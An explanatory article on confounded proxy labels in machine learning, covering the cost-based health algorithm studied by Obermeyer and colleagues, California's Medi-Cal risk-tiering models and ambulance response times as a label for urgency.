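# Confounded proxy labels in machine learning: when outcome measures reflect operating constraints instead of need

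## Proxy labels and how operating conditions enter them

Supervised machine learning uses past cases to find a rule for predicting an outcome. Each case pairs facts known beforehand with an outcome recorded afterwards, called the label, and the program looks for the rule that best predicts the label from those facts. This works as intended when the label is what people want to know, but often it is only a convenient stand-in. Organisations record what they spent or whom they admitted, and those records depend on their staffing and stock as well as on the people they serve.

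Suppose a landlord with two estates wants to predict which flats will need the most plumbing work next year. Nobody has surveyed the pipes, but the landlord has the plumbers' timesheets, so he trains a model to predict hours of plumbing per flat. The east estate has two resident plumbers, who attend to a dripping tap the same day. The west estate shares one plumber with three other sites, and its tenants put up with drips or fix them themselves. The timesheets therefore show five hours a year for an east flat and two for a west flat with identical pipes. The model will predict quite accurately that west flats will get less plumbing, but the landlord will read this as a prediction that they need less.

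The *target* is the quantity the decision-maker cares about, here the hours of work a flat needs. The data often do not contain it. The *features* are the facts the model receives about each case, such as the age of the building and the address. The *proxy label* is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict in place of the target, here the hours on the timesheet. An *operational factor* is a condition of the service that changes the proxy label but not the target, here the number of plumbers. When the features also reveal the operational factor, as the address does here, the label is a *confounded proxy label*, and the model learns the factor as if it were the target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) defines the target similarly, as whatever a system claims to predict, and warns against treating it as interchangeable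 with the variable that measures it.

Developers use proxy labels partly because of where their data come from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a review of prediction tools in public services and medicine, points out that much health-care data exists to support insurance billing, so a developer who predicts cost is using what the institution happened to collect. The review also distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as a person's true criminal behaviour, from targets that somebody could measure at extra expense, such as detailed health needs. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) observes that health data measure the features imperfectly as well as the outcome, and that models can reproduce and even magnify the errors.

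### The causal structure and the additive case

Let N be need (the target), C the operational factor, Y the proxy label and X the features. Both N and C cause Y, since a flat with bad pipes gets more hours on the timesheet, and so does a flat with a plumber next door. X also carries information about both, because a building's age is evidence about its pipes and its address is evidence about which plumbers serve it. The model receives only X and Y, and neither shows how much of the time on a timesheet was due to the pipes and how much to the staffing.

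Suppose the two causes simply add up:

Y = N + bC + e

Here b is the amount by which one unit of the operational factor moves the label, and e is random noise that averages zero whatever the features. A model that minimises squared error, given enough data and enough flexibility, ends up predicting the average label among cases with the same features, written E[Y | X]. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

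E[Y | X] = E[N | X] + b·E[C | X]

The term E[N | X] is the best possible prediction of need from these features. The term b·E[C | X] is error, and its size depends on how well the features predict the operational factor.

Let C be 1 on the short-staffed west estate and 0 on the east, let b be −3, and let every flat need five hours. With the address among the features, the model predicts two hours in the west and five in the east. If the address and everything correlated with it are removed, and the estates are equally large, E[C | X] is one half and the model predicts three and a half hours for every flat. Each prediction is an hour and a half too low, but because the error is the same for every flat, it doesn't affect a landlord who only wants to rank them. Real cases mostly lie in between. If the address is gone but the estate can still be guessed correctly from the tenants' phone numbers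 nine times in ten, the model predicts 2.3 hours for a flat whose number suggests the west estate and 4.7 for one whose number suggests the east.

In the additive case, then, the error varies between cases only to the extent that the features reveal C. Some features, such as a hospital's name, a postcode or the hour of the day, can reveal it obviously. Others are less obvious. *Toward universal representations of the living* gives the frequency of laboratory tests and the density of clinical notes as examples of strong predictors that may reflect access to care rather than how ill the patient is. Adding a feature can therefore make predictions of the target worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) illustrate this with geography in models trained on arrests in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*.

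More data does not help, because it only brings the model closer to E[Y | X], which is the wrong quantity. The landlord also cannot find the error by examining the timesheets, because they would look the same if the west flats had newer pipes and really needed three hours less.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a closely related result and test it, with gender in place of staffing. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores (4 to 20 points) as the truth. They then biased the scores by raising men's by b points on average and lowering women's by b, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. The models had no gender field and worked mainly from text embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts a document. To measure bias, the researchers used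 language models to alter names, pronouns and other cues so that the same application looked male or female, and compared the predictions. Their formula for the gap between the two predictions is the gap under clean labels plus 2b times the change in the probability, estimated from the features, that the applicant is male. That change was 0.91, so about nine tenths of the injected advantage should reappear in the predictions, and the measured gaps broadly followed the formula. The proof assumes that the error added to the scores depends only on the group, which is a strong assumption for a hospital.

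Isley and colleagues also found that, even with clean labels, the model rated the male versions 0.64 points lower on average (with a margin of 0.56). They suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to the scores and correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. Models with a broader set of features showed virtually no gap. The same could happen with operating conditions, so differences between hospitals call for caution. If a model predicts low need at one hospital, it may have learned the effect of the hospital's staffing, or it may be using the hospital's name as a substitute for a real difference between patients that nobody recorded.

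*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also found that biased labels harmed fairness more when the features revealed more about group membership. On the two datasets where the features revealed little about it, even the highest level of label bias tested made no significant difference.

### Random error and systematic error

Random error in a label is a much milder problem because it averages out. If the plumbers fill in their timesheets carelessly and the entries scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of four hours, the average over 100 similar flats will be off by about 0.4 hours, and the average over 10,000 by about 0.04. A larger sample does not recover the three hours missing from every west flat.

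Economists call measurement error *classical* when it averages zero and is independent of the true value. Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel Using Linked Survey*, sets out the standard result for linear regression. Classical error in the outcome makes the estimates less precise, but they still converge on the right values, provided the error is also unrelated to whatever else the regression leaves unexplained. Non-classical error in the outcome biases them. *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (2020) defines error as non-classical when the average recorded value, among cases with the same true value and the same features, differs from that true value. A west flat that needs five hours and gets two on average meets this condition. The classical assumption also fails in ordinary data. Thurow compared the earnings German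 survey respondents reported with those their employers had reported, and found that respondents understated their earnings on average and that the size of the error was correlated with the true figure.

Random error in yes-or-no labels does not average out entirely. If clerks flip one label in ten at random, a true risk of 80% shows up as 74% and a true risk of 20% as 26%, so the predictions move towards 50% but keep their order. An operational factor can also act as random noise. Apart from C's overall average, whatever part of C the features do not predict averages out, as random recording errors do.

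The systematic difference between a proxy label and its target is called *label bias*. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two hypothetical engineers to explain why the usual remedy, collecting more data, does not fix it. One engineer has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. The other has a model that predicts human ratings of job candidates and rates women low. Collecting more data on women does not help in this case, because the new ratings come from the same raters.

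Collecting more data with a biased label can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) used census records in which the label was an income above $50,000, which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women had. The researchers created a fictional target by relabelling randomly chosen women as positive until the two rates matched. They then let a program acquire recorded labels one at a time, up to 200, choosing cases to improve both accuracy and fairness. As the data grew, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured on the recorded labels but widened when measured on the fictional target. Accuracy was lower for men on the recorded labels and lower for women on the fictional target. Because the researchers invented the target, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.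 The paper also makes the more general point that whether a label is biased depends on what one wanted to predict, so nobody can establish it from the data alone.

### Four routes from operations into a label

Operating conditions reach labels by at least four routes, and the additive formula fits some of them better than others.

Under rationing, a service has fewer places than people who need them, and the label records who got a place. For example, a hospital might admit patients whose need exceeds some threshold, which staff raise as the beds fill up. A patient who would be admitted when the hospital is quiet could then be sent home when it is nearly full. A model trained on admissions estimates the chance that need exceeded the threshold at the time, so any feature that indicates how full the hospital was will affect the estimate.

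*Delay* affects labels that record a length of time, because waiting in a queue adds to the total. This fits the additive formula most closely, since the recorded time is the time the case needed plus the time spent waiting. The direction of the error depends on what the time is used to measure. A queue makes cases look less urgent than they were if a quick response is treated as a sign of urgency. When length of stay is used to measure severity, patients who have to wait to be discharged look sicker than they were.

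A shop cannot sell more than it has, so its stock *caps* its recorded sales. Statisticians call this *censoring*. When sales equal the stock, the record shows only that demand reached that limit. The additive result does not hold here, because the error depends on demand. A bakery that bakes 40 loaves every day records 30 sales when customers want 30, and 40 when they want 60. The error is zero on the quiet day and 20 loaves on the busy one, even though the stock never varied and no feature could help predict it. Capping therefore hides the cases of highest demand, which a planner most wants to find.

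Operating conditions can also affect recording, so that something happens but nobody writes it down. When a data set treats an untested patient as healthy, the label may record absence of testing and not absence of disease, as Adebamowo and colleagues put it. Imagine two clinics where 10% of patients have some disease. One clinic tests 80% of its patients, picked at random, and the other tests 20%. With a perfect test, the records show the disease in 8% of patients at the first clinic and 2% at the second. A model that receives the clinic's name will predict a fourfold difference in risk, although the true risk is the same. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes a related problem, which is that resource limits can also shape the diagnoses clinicians do write down.

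The recording route also occurs outside medicine. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts homelessness from the use of homelessness services. This label misses people who sleep in their cars or on a friend's couch. To partly address this, the developers counted service use over twelve months, so that the period always included a winter, when most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point. They note that the same label would miss more people in warmer places.

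A single label can take several of these routes at once.

### Selective labels, treatment effects and the Guerdan framework

Two neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with a confounded proxy label, and they call for different remedies.

*Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. A bank, for example, learns who repays only among the people to whom it lent money. Its repayment records may be accurate, but they cover a non-random subset of applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the earlier decision allowed anyone to observe it and 0 if not. The two clinics fit the same equation, with Z indicating whether the patient had a test. An analyst who knows which patients went untested can treat their outcomes as missing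 and so has a selective-labels problem, while one who records those patients as healthy creates a false label.

Missing outcomes are a problem even when they are known to be missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines neurological prognosis, where a patient's treatment can determine whether a recovery is ever observed. It uses standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and compares the model's predictions for the rest with experts' estimates, which the paper calls imperfect, of what would have happened.

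*Treatment effects* arise when an intervention changes the outcome itself. If a patient at high risk of falling gets a nurse at the bedside and does not fall, the label "no fall" is correct, but it doesn't show how likely a fall was without the nurse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* uses notation in which each person has one potential outcome per possible decision, Y(0) without the intervention and Y(1) with it. The data contain only the outcome under the decision that was actually made. A model trained on pooled records averages over past decisions, so its predictions become outdated when practice changes. The review uses a borrowed term, "zombie predictions", for risk scores that ignore recent reforms of the bail system and so overestimate risk.

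An operational factor, by definition, changes the label but not the target, whereas a treatment changes the target. In practice, the same factor can do both. For example, a short-staffed ward may record fewer complications and also cause more of them.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, place all of these problems in one causal diagram. The unobserved target and the observed proxy are at its centre, connected by a set of assumptions they call a measurement model. Human decision-makers act on the predictive model's features and also on information it lacks, such as a phone call or a test result that has just arrived. Their decisions may affect both the target and the proxy. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues use the diagram to derive five sources of what they call target variable bias.

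| Source | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the target | Re-arrest stands in for reoffending |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Tutoring keeps a student from failing |
| Selective labels | Outcomes exist only under one decision | Courts observe re-arrest only among people released on bail |
| Selection bias | Facts about people shaped past decisions, so the outcome data over- or under-represent some groups | A group that courts often denied bail has few recorded outcomes |
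| Confounding | Something unmeasured influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor acted on a test result that the model never received |

Measurement error can occur in any prediction task. The other four can occur only when the decision the model informs also affects the outcome, as it does in bail decisions but not in counting the calories in a photographed meal.

A confounded proxy label belongs in the row for outcome measurement error. The error has an identifiable cause, and the features reveal that cause. "Confounding" in the last row refers to something else, an unmeasured influence on both a decision and its outcome. In a confounded proxy label, the label mixes the operational factor with need, which can happen even where no decision changes the outcome.

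### AUROC and calibration

Developers mostly judge a predictive model by two properties, and a confounded proxy label can leave both looking excellent.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a random case with the event a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match the actual frequency of the event. Among cases to which a calibrated model assigns a risk of 10%, about 10% have the event. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's AUROC was 0.91 and would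 stay the same if all its risk estimates were divided by 100, but women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

In the additive case, an error that is the same for everyone harms calibration but leaves the ranking intact, while an error that varies with the features can harm both. The usual test doesn't reveal this harm because it compares the predictions with more of the same proxy labels instead of with the target. In the two-clinic example, a model whose only input is the patient's clinic predicts 8% at one and 2% at the other. It is perfectly calibrated to the recorded diagnoses and has an AUROC of about 0.66 on them, but its AUROC for the disease itself is 0.5, and it understates the risk at both clinics.

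This is why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call the mechanism harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. A widely used algorithm that predicted health-care spending looked well calibrated across racial groups as long as evaluators checked it against spending. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that strong performance on the proxy is not enough to show that a model predicts the target validly. They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which evaluators ask what would still worry them if the model predicted the proxy perfectly. The landlord, for example, would still send the plumbers east even with a perfect forecast of next year's timesheets.

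## Health-care spending as a label for medical need

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who should get it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

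The study compared 6,079 primary-care patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using records from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, 71% commercially and 29% through Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers deliberately left race out. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent the patient's primary-care doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help.

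The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the label was total medical spending in the coming year. The researchers could see this mismatch because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and label, and the patients' health records. Most outside studies of commercial algorithms have had to guess at these.

### Calibration for cost and for health

The usual check for bias compares the average outcomes of patients from different groups who have the same score. The algorithm roughly passed this check when the outcome was spending. At the median score, later spending averaged $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

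Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, which reflects blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using other studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these differences imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

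An algorithm can predict cost accurately and still misjudge medical need because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Simple averages hide this gap because Black patients were sicker, with 1.9 chronic conditions each against 1.2, and cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). The gap shrinks to $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses, so part of it reflects which illnesses people had. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

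In the additive formula, the $1,801 belongs to the term b·E[C | X], where C is access to care. Leaving race out of the inputs did not remove this gap, because the claims still reflected access. A patient who saw no specialists last year, for whatever reason, will probably see few next year. The cost check shows that the algorithm had learned the gap. If the scores had reflected illness alone, Black patients would have cost noticeably less than White patients with the same score, but they cost slightly more.

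The researchers ran a simulation to express the disparity as a number of places on the programme. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity but doesn't predict what a better algorithm would achieve. The swaps used the patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance. They also only replaced White patients with Black patients, whereas a ranking by health would bring in sick White patients with low scores too.

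### Unequal access among insured patients

Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues draw two explanations from earlier research. Poverty can make it harder to get to a clinic, take time off work or find child care. Apart from poverty, race can affect care through discrimination, poor communication or mistrust of doctors. They cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. The study of the algorithm does not show how much poverty and race each contributed to the gap.

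The cause here is therefore unequal access among insured patients more than a shortage of capacity. The landlord's west estate had too few plumbers, so hiring another would have corrected the timesheets as well as getting the taps repaired. A hospital could hire more specialists and still record lower spending on patients who cannot get there during working hours or who do not trust the doctors. Some of these barriers come from the service, such as a clinic's location, while others come from the patients' own lives. Few of them appear in insurance claims, so a developer cannot simply estimate the access term and subtract it, and the researchers changed the label instead.

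### Replacing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on a random two thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The models used the same kind of inputs, again without race, and the same training procedure. They differed only in the label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

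| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model best predicted the outcome it was trained on, but the others were close. The largest gap was in total cost, where patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. That difference might matter to an insurer. The two models were almost level on avoidable costs, which the programme is meant to prevent, but the Black share of the selected group was nearly twice as high under the chronic-conditions model. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy would have had little reason to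 think the choice of label mattered.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure of bias, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer next tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. That is a strong result for a single change, but the bias was measured in chronic conditions, and the new label was itself partly a measure of health.

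Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers do not need new statistical techniques, such as methods that remove the correlation between predictions and race. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue that popular formal fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. Others have since reused the hospital study's data to train models with fewer features and to test a bias check called AEquity.

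### How far doctors corrected the scores

The scores alone did not determine who joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues examined whether doctors had noticed that some patients were sicker than their scores indicated. Of the patients who enrolled (1.3% of the sample), 19.2% were Black. The researchers compared this share with the results of four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

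| Way of choosing patients | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The paper reports that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate their effect, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients were also no sicker than a random draw from people with similar scores. Doctors may not be solely responsible for this, since enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had kept their insurance. But the figures don't support the idea that a doctor's review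 will make up for a bad label.

### Diagnosed conditions as a label

A count of chronic conditions is also an indirect measure of need, because it includes a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed and recorded it. Adebamowo and colleagues list documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease, alongside cost as a proxy for need. As in the example of the two clinics, a model trained on diagnoses will rate a group as healthier if doctors have found less of its illness. The cost model erred in the same way, also because some patients see doctors less.

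If Black patients at the hospital had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the real gap in health was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Missed diagnoses therefore don't undermine the finding that the cost-based scores were biased, but they do limit the benefit of training a model on the count instead, because it would still understate the need of people with undiagnosed illnesses. The count also ignores severity, so an underactive thyroid adds as much to it as heart failure.

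Checking the new model requires another measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating decision-support systems before deployment, sets three conditions for this measure. It must not be a function of the training label or of the features used to construct that label, it must come from outside the training pipeline, and a clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of services. If no available measure qualifies, the framework treats the result as informative only. By this standard, the number of chronic conditions can be used to check a model trained on cost, but not one trained on the number of chronic conditions. Blood pressure and blood sugar would be better for checking the second model, although the hospital has readings only for patients who came in.

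### Need and benefit

Even with a perfect measure of need, the hospital might enrol the wrong patients. It wanted those whom the programme would help most, and health systems generally assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. In the MIT lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) calls this the key assumption because it turns a causal question into a prediction problem.

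Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of being hospitalised next year, which a nurse support programme would reduce to 55%, and another has a 30% chance, which the programme would reduce to 15%. A model that ranks patients by risk puts the first one ahead. But enrolling a hundred patients like the first would prevent five admissions, while a hundred like the second would prevent fifteen. In the notation of potential outcomes, need is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the programme, and benefit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected reduction from the programme. Ranking by need and ranking by benefit give the same order only if benefit rises with need.

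Obermeyer and colleagues give reasons for choosing a label closer to benefit. Care management works mostly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. It does not reduce costs overall, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. These effects favour avoidable cost over total cost as a label, but avoidable cost still measures what will happen to patients, not how much the programme would change it. Estimating that change requires a randomised trial or a comparison of similar patients with and without the programme.

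Past enrolment also complicates the estimate of need, because any patients the programme helped look low-risk in the records. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a simple correction, which is to train only on patients who were not enrolled. This gives the right answer if the features capture everything that influenced both enrolment and the outcome, and if every kind of patient sometimes went without the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks at their hospital to rule out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used.

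Choosing patients by benefit also raises an ethical problem. *Big Data Analytics and the Struggle for Equity in Health Care* warns that more precise predictions could direct scarce care towards the groups with the best ratio of benefit to cost, to the disadvantage of minorities who respond differently to treatments developed for the majority. A patient who cannot get to appointments may also gain little from a programme that depends on them. Ranking by measured benefit would then reintroduce the effect of unequal access, this time as a real difference in what the programme achieves. Whichever label it uses, a health system has to decide whether it owes help to the sickest patients or to those it can help most.

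### Regulation and practice

Within days of the study, on October 25, 2019, New York's health commissioner and superintendent of financial services wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive about an algorithm called Impact Pro. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* names Optum as the developer and quotes the letter as calling the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

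California's Welfare and Institutions Code, as published by FindLaw, regulates the algorithms that assess members' risk in Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes. These algorithms must account for disease burden relative to use of services, and for risk factors "beyond cost and historical utilization". The state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) has built its own algorithm, which adds a uniform measure of risk to the various tools, many of them proprietary, that Medi-Cal health plans already use. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, the plans must use the algorithm's risk tiers from January 1, 2027, to decide whom to contact first and how often to assess people.

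DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes the first version, which has ten models, five for adults and five for children, trained on claims and eligibility records from 2016 to 2023. None predicts cost. For adults, the physical-health label is positive if the person dies, develops a new serious illness, has an unplanned hospital admission or makes three or more emergency visits within a year. Other models predict psychiatric crises, drug overdoses and housing insecurity.

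The most original labels record care that people did not get. One is positive for adults who have been in hospital or an emergency department and do not see a primary-care doctor in the following year. Another is positive for people with diabetes or hypertension whose prescriptions cover less than 80% of days. Low use of services can therefore count as a sign of unmet need in these models, whereas in a cost model it counts as a sign of good health. DHCS reports that underuse was among the main reasons the algorithm rated people, especially adults, as high risk.

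Most of these labels still depend on access to care, however. A new illness counts only if a doctor records it, and most of the underuse labels require an earlier diagnosis or visit. One exception is the label for adults who have no claims for two years and then none in the next year, but it does not distinguish healthy people who have no reason to see a doctor from sick people who have given up trying. For a related reason, DHCS left people who also have Medicare out of the underuse models. Their Medicare claims were missing from the data, so they would have seemed to go without care they had received. Death does not depend on a diagnosis, but it is hard to predict. According to Autor's slides, fewer than 10% of Medicare patients who died within a year had a predicted risk above 50% at the start of that year.

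DHCS also checked whether the algorithm worked similarly well for groups defined by race, language, sex or recent enrolment. For each group, it calculated the share of people with a bad outcome whom the algorithm had flagged, and aimed for this to be within 20% of the statewide average. All but one group of adults and all but one group of children met this standard. But the check uses the same labels as the training, so it has the same weakness as the cost calibration at Obermeyer's hospital, and a group whose illnesses go unrecorded could pass it. Health plans also compared the algorithm's ratings of 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk members with their own assessments, which was potentially more useful.

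DHCS has also dealt sensibly with limited capacity. It decided that at most about 10% of members should be rated high risk, because that is roughly how many the plans can assess and engage. This limit affects the cutoff for high risk but not what the models learn, so DHCS can move the cutoff without retraining the models if the plans hire more nurses.

Cost labels are still in use. In *Finding the Right Five Percent*, Bacaj (2026), an executive at Conifer Health Solutions, defends projected cost as a "practical proxy for clinical severity". Conifer sells care-management services to employers and health plans. Bacaj argues that the recording of illness varies widely between populations, while high expected cost correlates strongly with complexity and the need for coordinated care. Uneven recording is a fair objection to counting diagnoses, but the correlation does not show that cost is a sound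 label, because cost and need were also highly correlated in Obermeyer's data and the scores were still badly biased. Cost also has the same problem as diagnoses, since an undetected illness generates few bills for its treatment.

Spending is a good label when the goal is to predict spending. An insurer setting premiums or reserves needs to know what its members will cost, including any effects of poor access. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes this use from finding people who would benefit from more care, for which it notes that spending alone may be the wrong criterion.

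Medicare pays private insurers more than $450 billion a year to cover people through Medicare Advantage, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025). Stanford Health Policy's *Policy Brief* explains that the payment for each person comes from a regression that predicts spending from demographic characteristics and medical conditions. If a group has received too little care in the past, a formula fitted to its past spending will tend to budget too little for it again. The *Policy Brief* proposes setting fair spending targets for such groups and offers two algorithms for reaching them. This approach keeps spending as the outcome but changes the target amounts.

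Developers now also use language models to build predictive models, and the language models can influence the choice of label. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Zhang and Coston also asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for several settings, including health care, and checked whether the code allowed for the effects of past decisions. Without a hint, the code did this in none of the health-care answers from six models tested in August 2026 and in only 2% of those from five newer models. In 40% of the newer models' answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not adequately address it. When the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100% of answers across all settings were correct.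 Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models would identify a bad proxy, which they leave to further research.

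## Ambulance response time as a label for urgency

Ambulance dispatchers question each caller, give the call a priority code and send crews to the most urgent cases first. The target is urgency, meaning how much a patient stands to lose by waiting. Cardiac arrest is an extreme case. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (Lin, Long and Nguyen, 2026) cites a survival model in which about 49% of patients survive with immediate resuscitation and about 22% after a four-minute delay. Nobody can record this loss for an individual patient, because each patient either waits or doesn't. But every dispatch log contains the response time, from the call to the ambulance's arrival.

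Dispatchers send help first to the worst calls, so a short response time seems to indicate urgency. A developer could label past calls that got fast responses as urgent and train a model to recognise similar ones. No deployed model appears to do this, though some models predict response time itself to help plan services. The label is still tempting, and its faults are easier to trace than those of spending because dispatch logs contain separate times for each stage of the response.

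### Activation, travel and access to the patient

Lin and colleagues divide response time into three parts. Activation covers processing the call and getting a crew on the road. Travel is the drive to the address. Vertical access is the time it takes to reach the patient inside the building.

Activation depends most on the caller's condition, though only through the dispatcher's priority code. *Quantifying the Impact of Ambulance Ramping* (Tanveer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,850,575 ambulance attendances in Victoria, Australia, from January 2020 to March 2024. Victoria's priority codes run from 1 (lights and sirens) to 3 (not urgent), and Priority 0 marks the immediately life-threatening calls within Code 1. The table gives median times in minutes, with 90th percentiles in brackets.

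| Stage | Priority 0 | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to dispatch | 2.0 (11.7) | 2.1 (15.2) | 11.6 (59.4) | 29.4 (94.5) |
| Dispatch to arrival at the scene | 8.5 (23.1) | 9.5 (21.1) | 14.3 (29.6) | 20.7 (55.9) |

The wait for dispatch is about fifteen times as long for Code 3 calls as for Priority 0 calls, while the next stage takes only about two and a half times as long. Even the wait for dispatch separates the codes imperfectly, since one Code 1 call in ten waited more than 15 minutes, longer than the typical wait for a Code 2 call.

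Travel time also depends on the caller's condition, because crews drive differently in an emergency. In *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation*, Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ambulance trips from 2020 and 2021 in Skåne, in southern Sweden, and compared held-out trips with Google Maps estimates for the same areas, weekday and hour. Emergency trips took about 54% of the estimated time, urgent trips 70% and routine trips 87%. The paper describes this as a speed advantage of roughly 46% for emergency trips and 13% for routine ones, but these figures are savings in time.

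The exact percentages are unreliable. Google's service does not give estimates for past dates, so the researchers compared trips made during the pandemic with forecasts of much later traffic. They also knew only the area where each trip began and ended. A companion paper, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), adds that staff may log departures and arrivals early or late, and its data include trips between health facilities. But light pandemic traffic would have sped up all three groups, so it does not easily explain the gap between them.

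Abid and colleagues' model of travel times relied much more on place than on priority. Shuffling the priorities among the trips raised the model's average error by 1.2 minutes, while shuffling the areas of origin raised it by 14.6 minutes. A travel time therefore mainly reflects where the ambulance started and where it was going.

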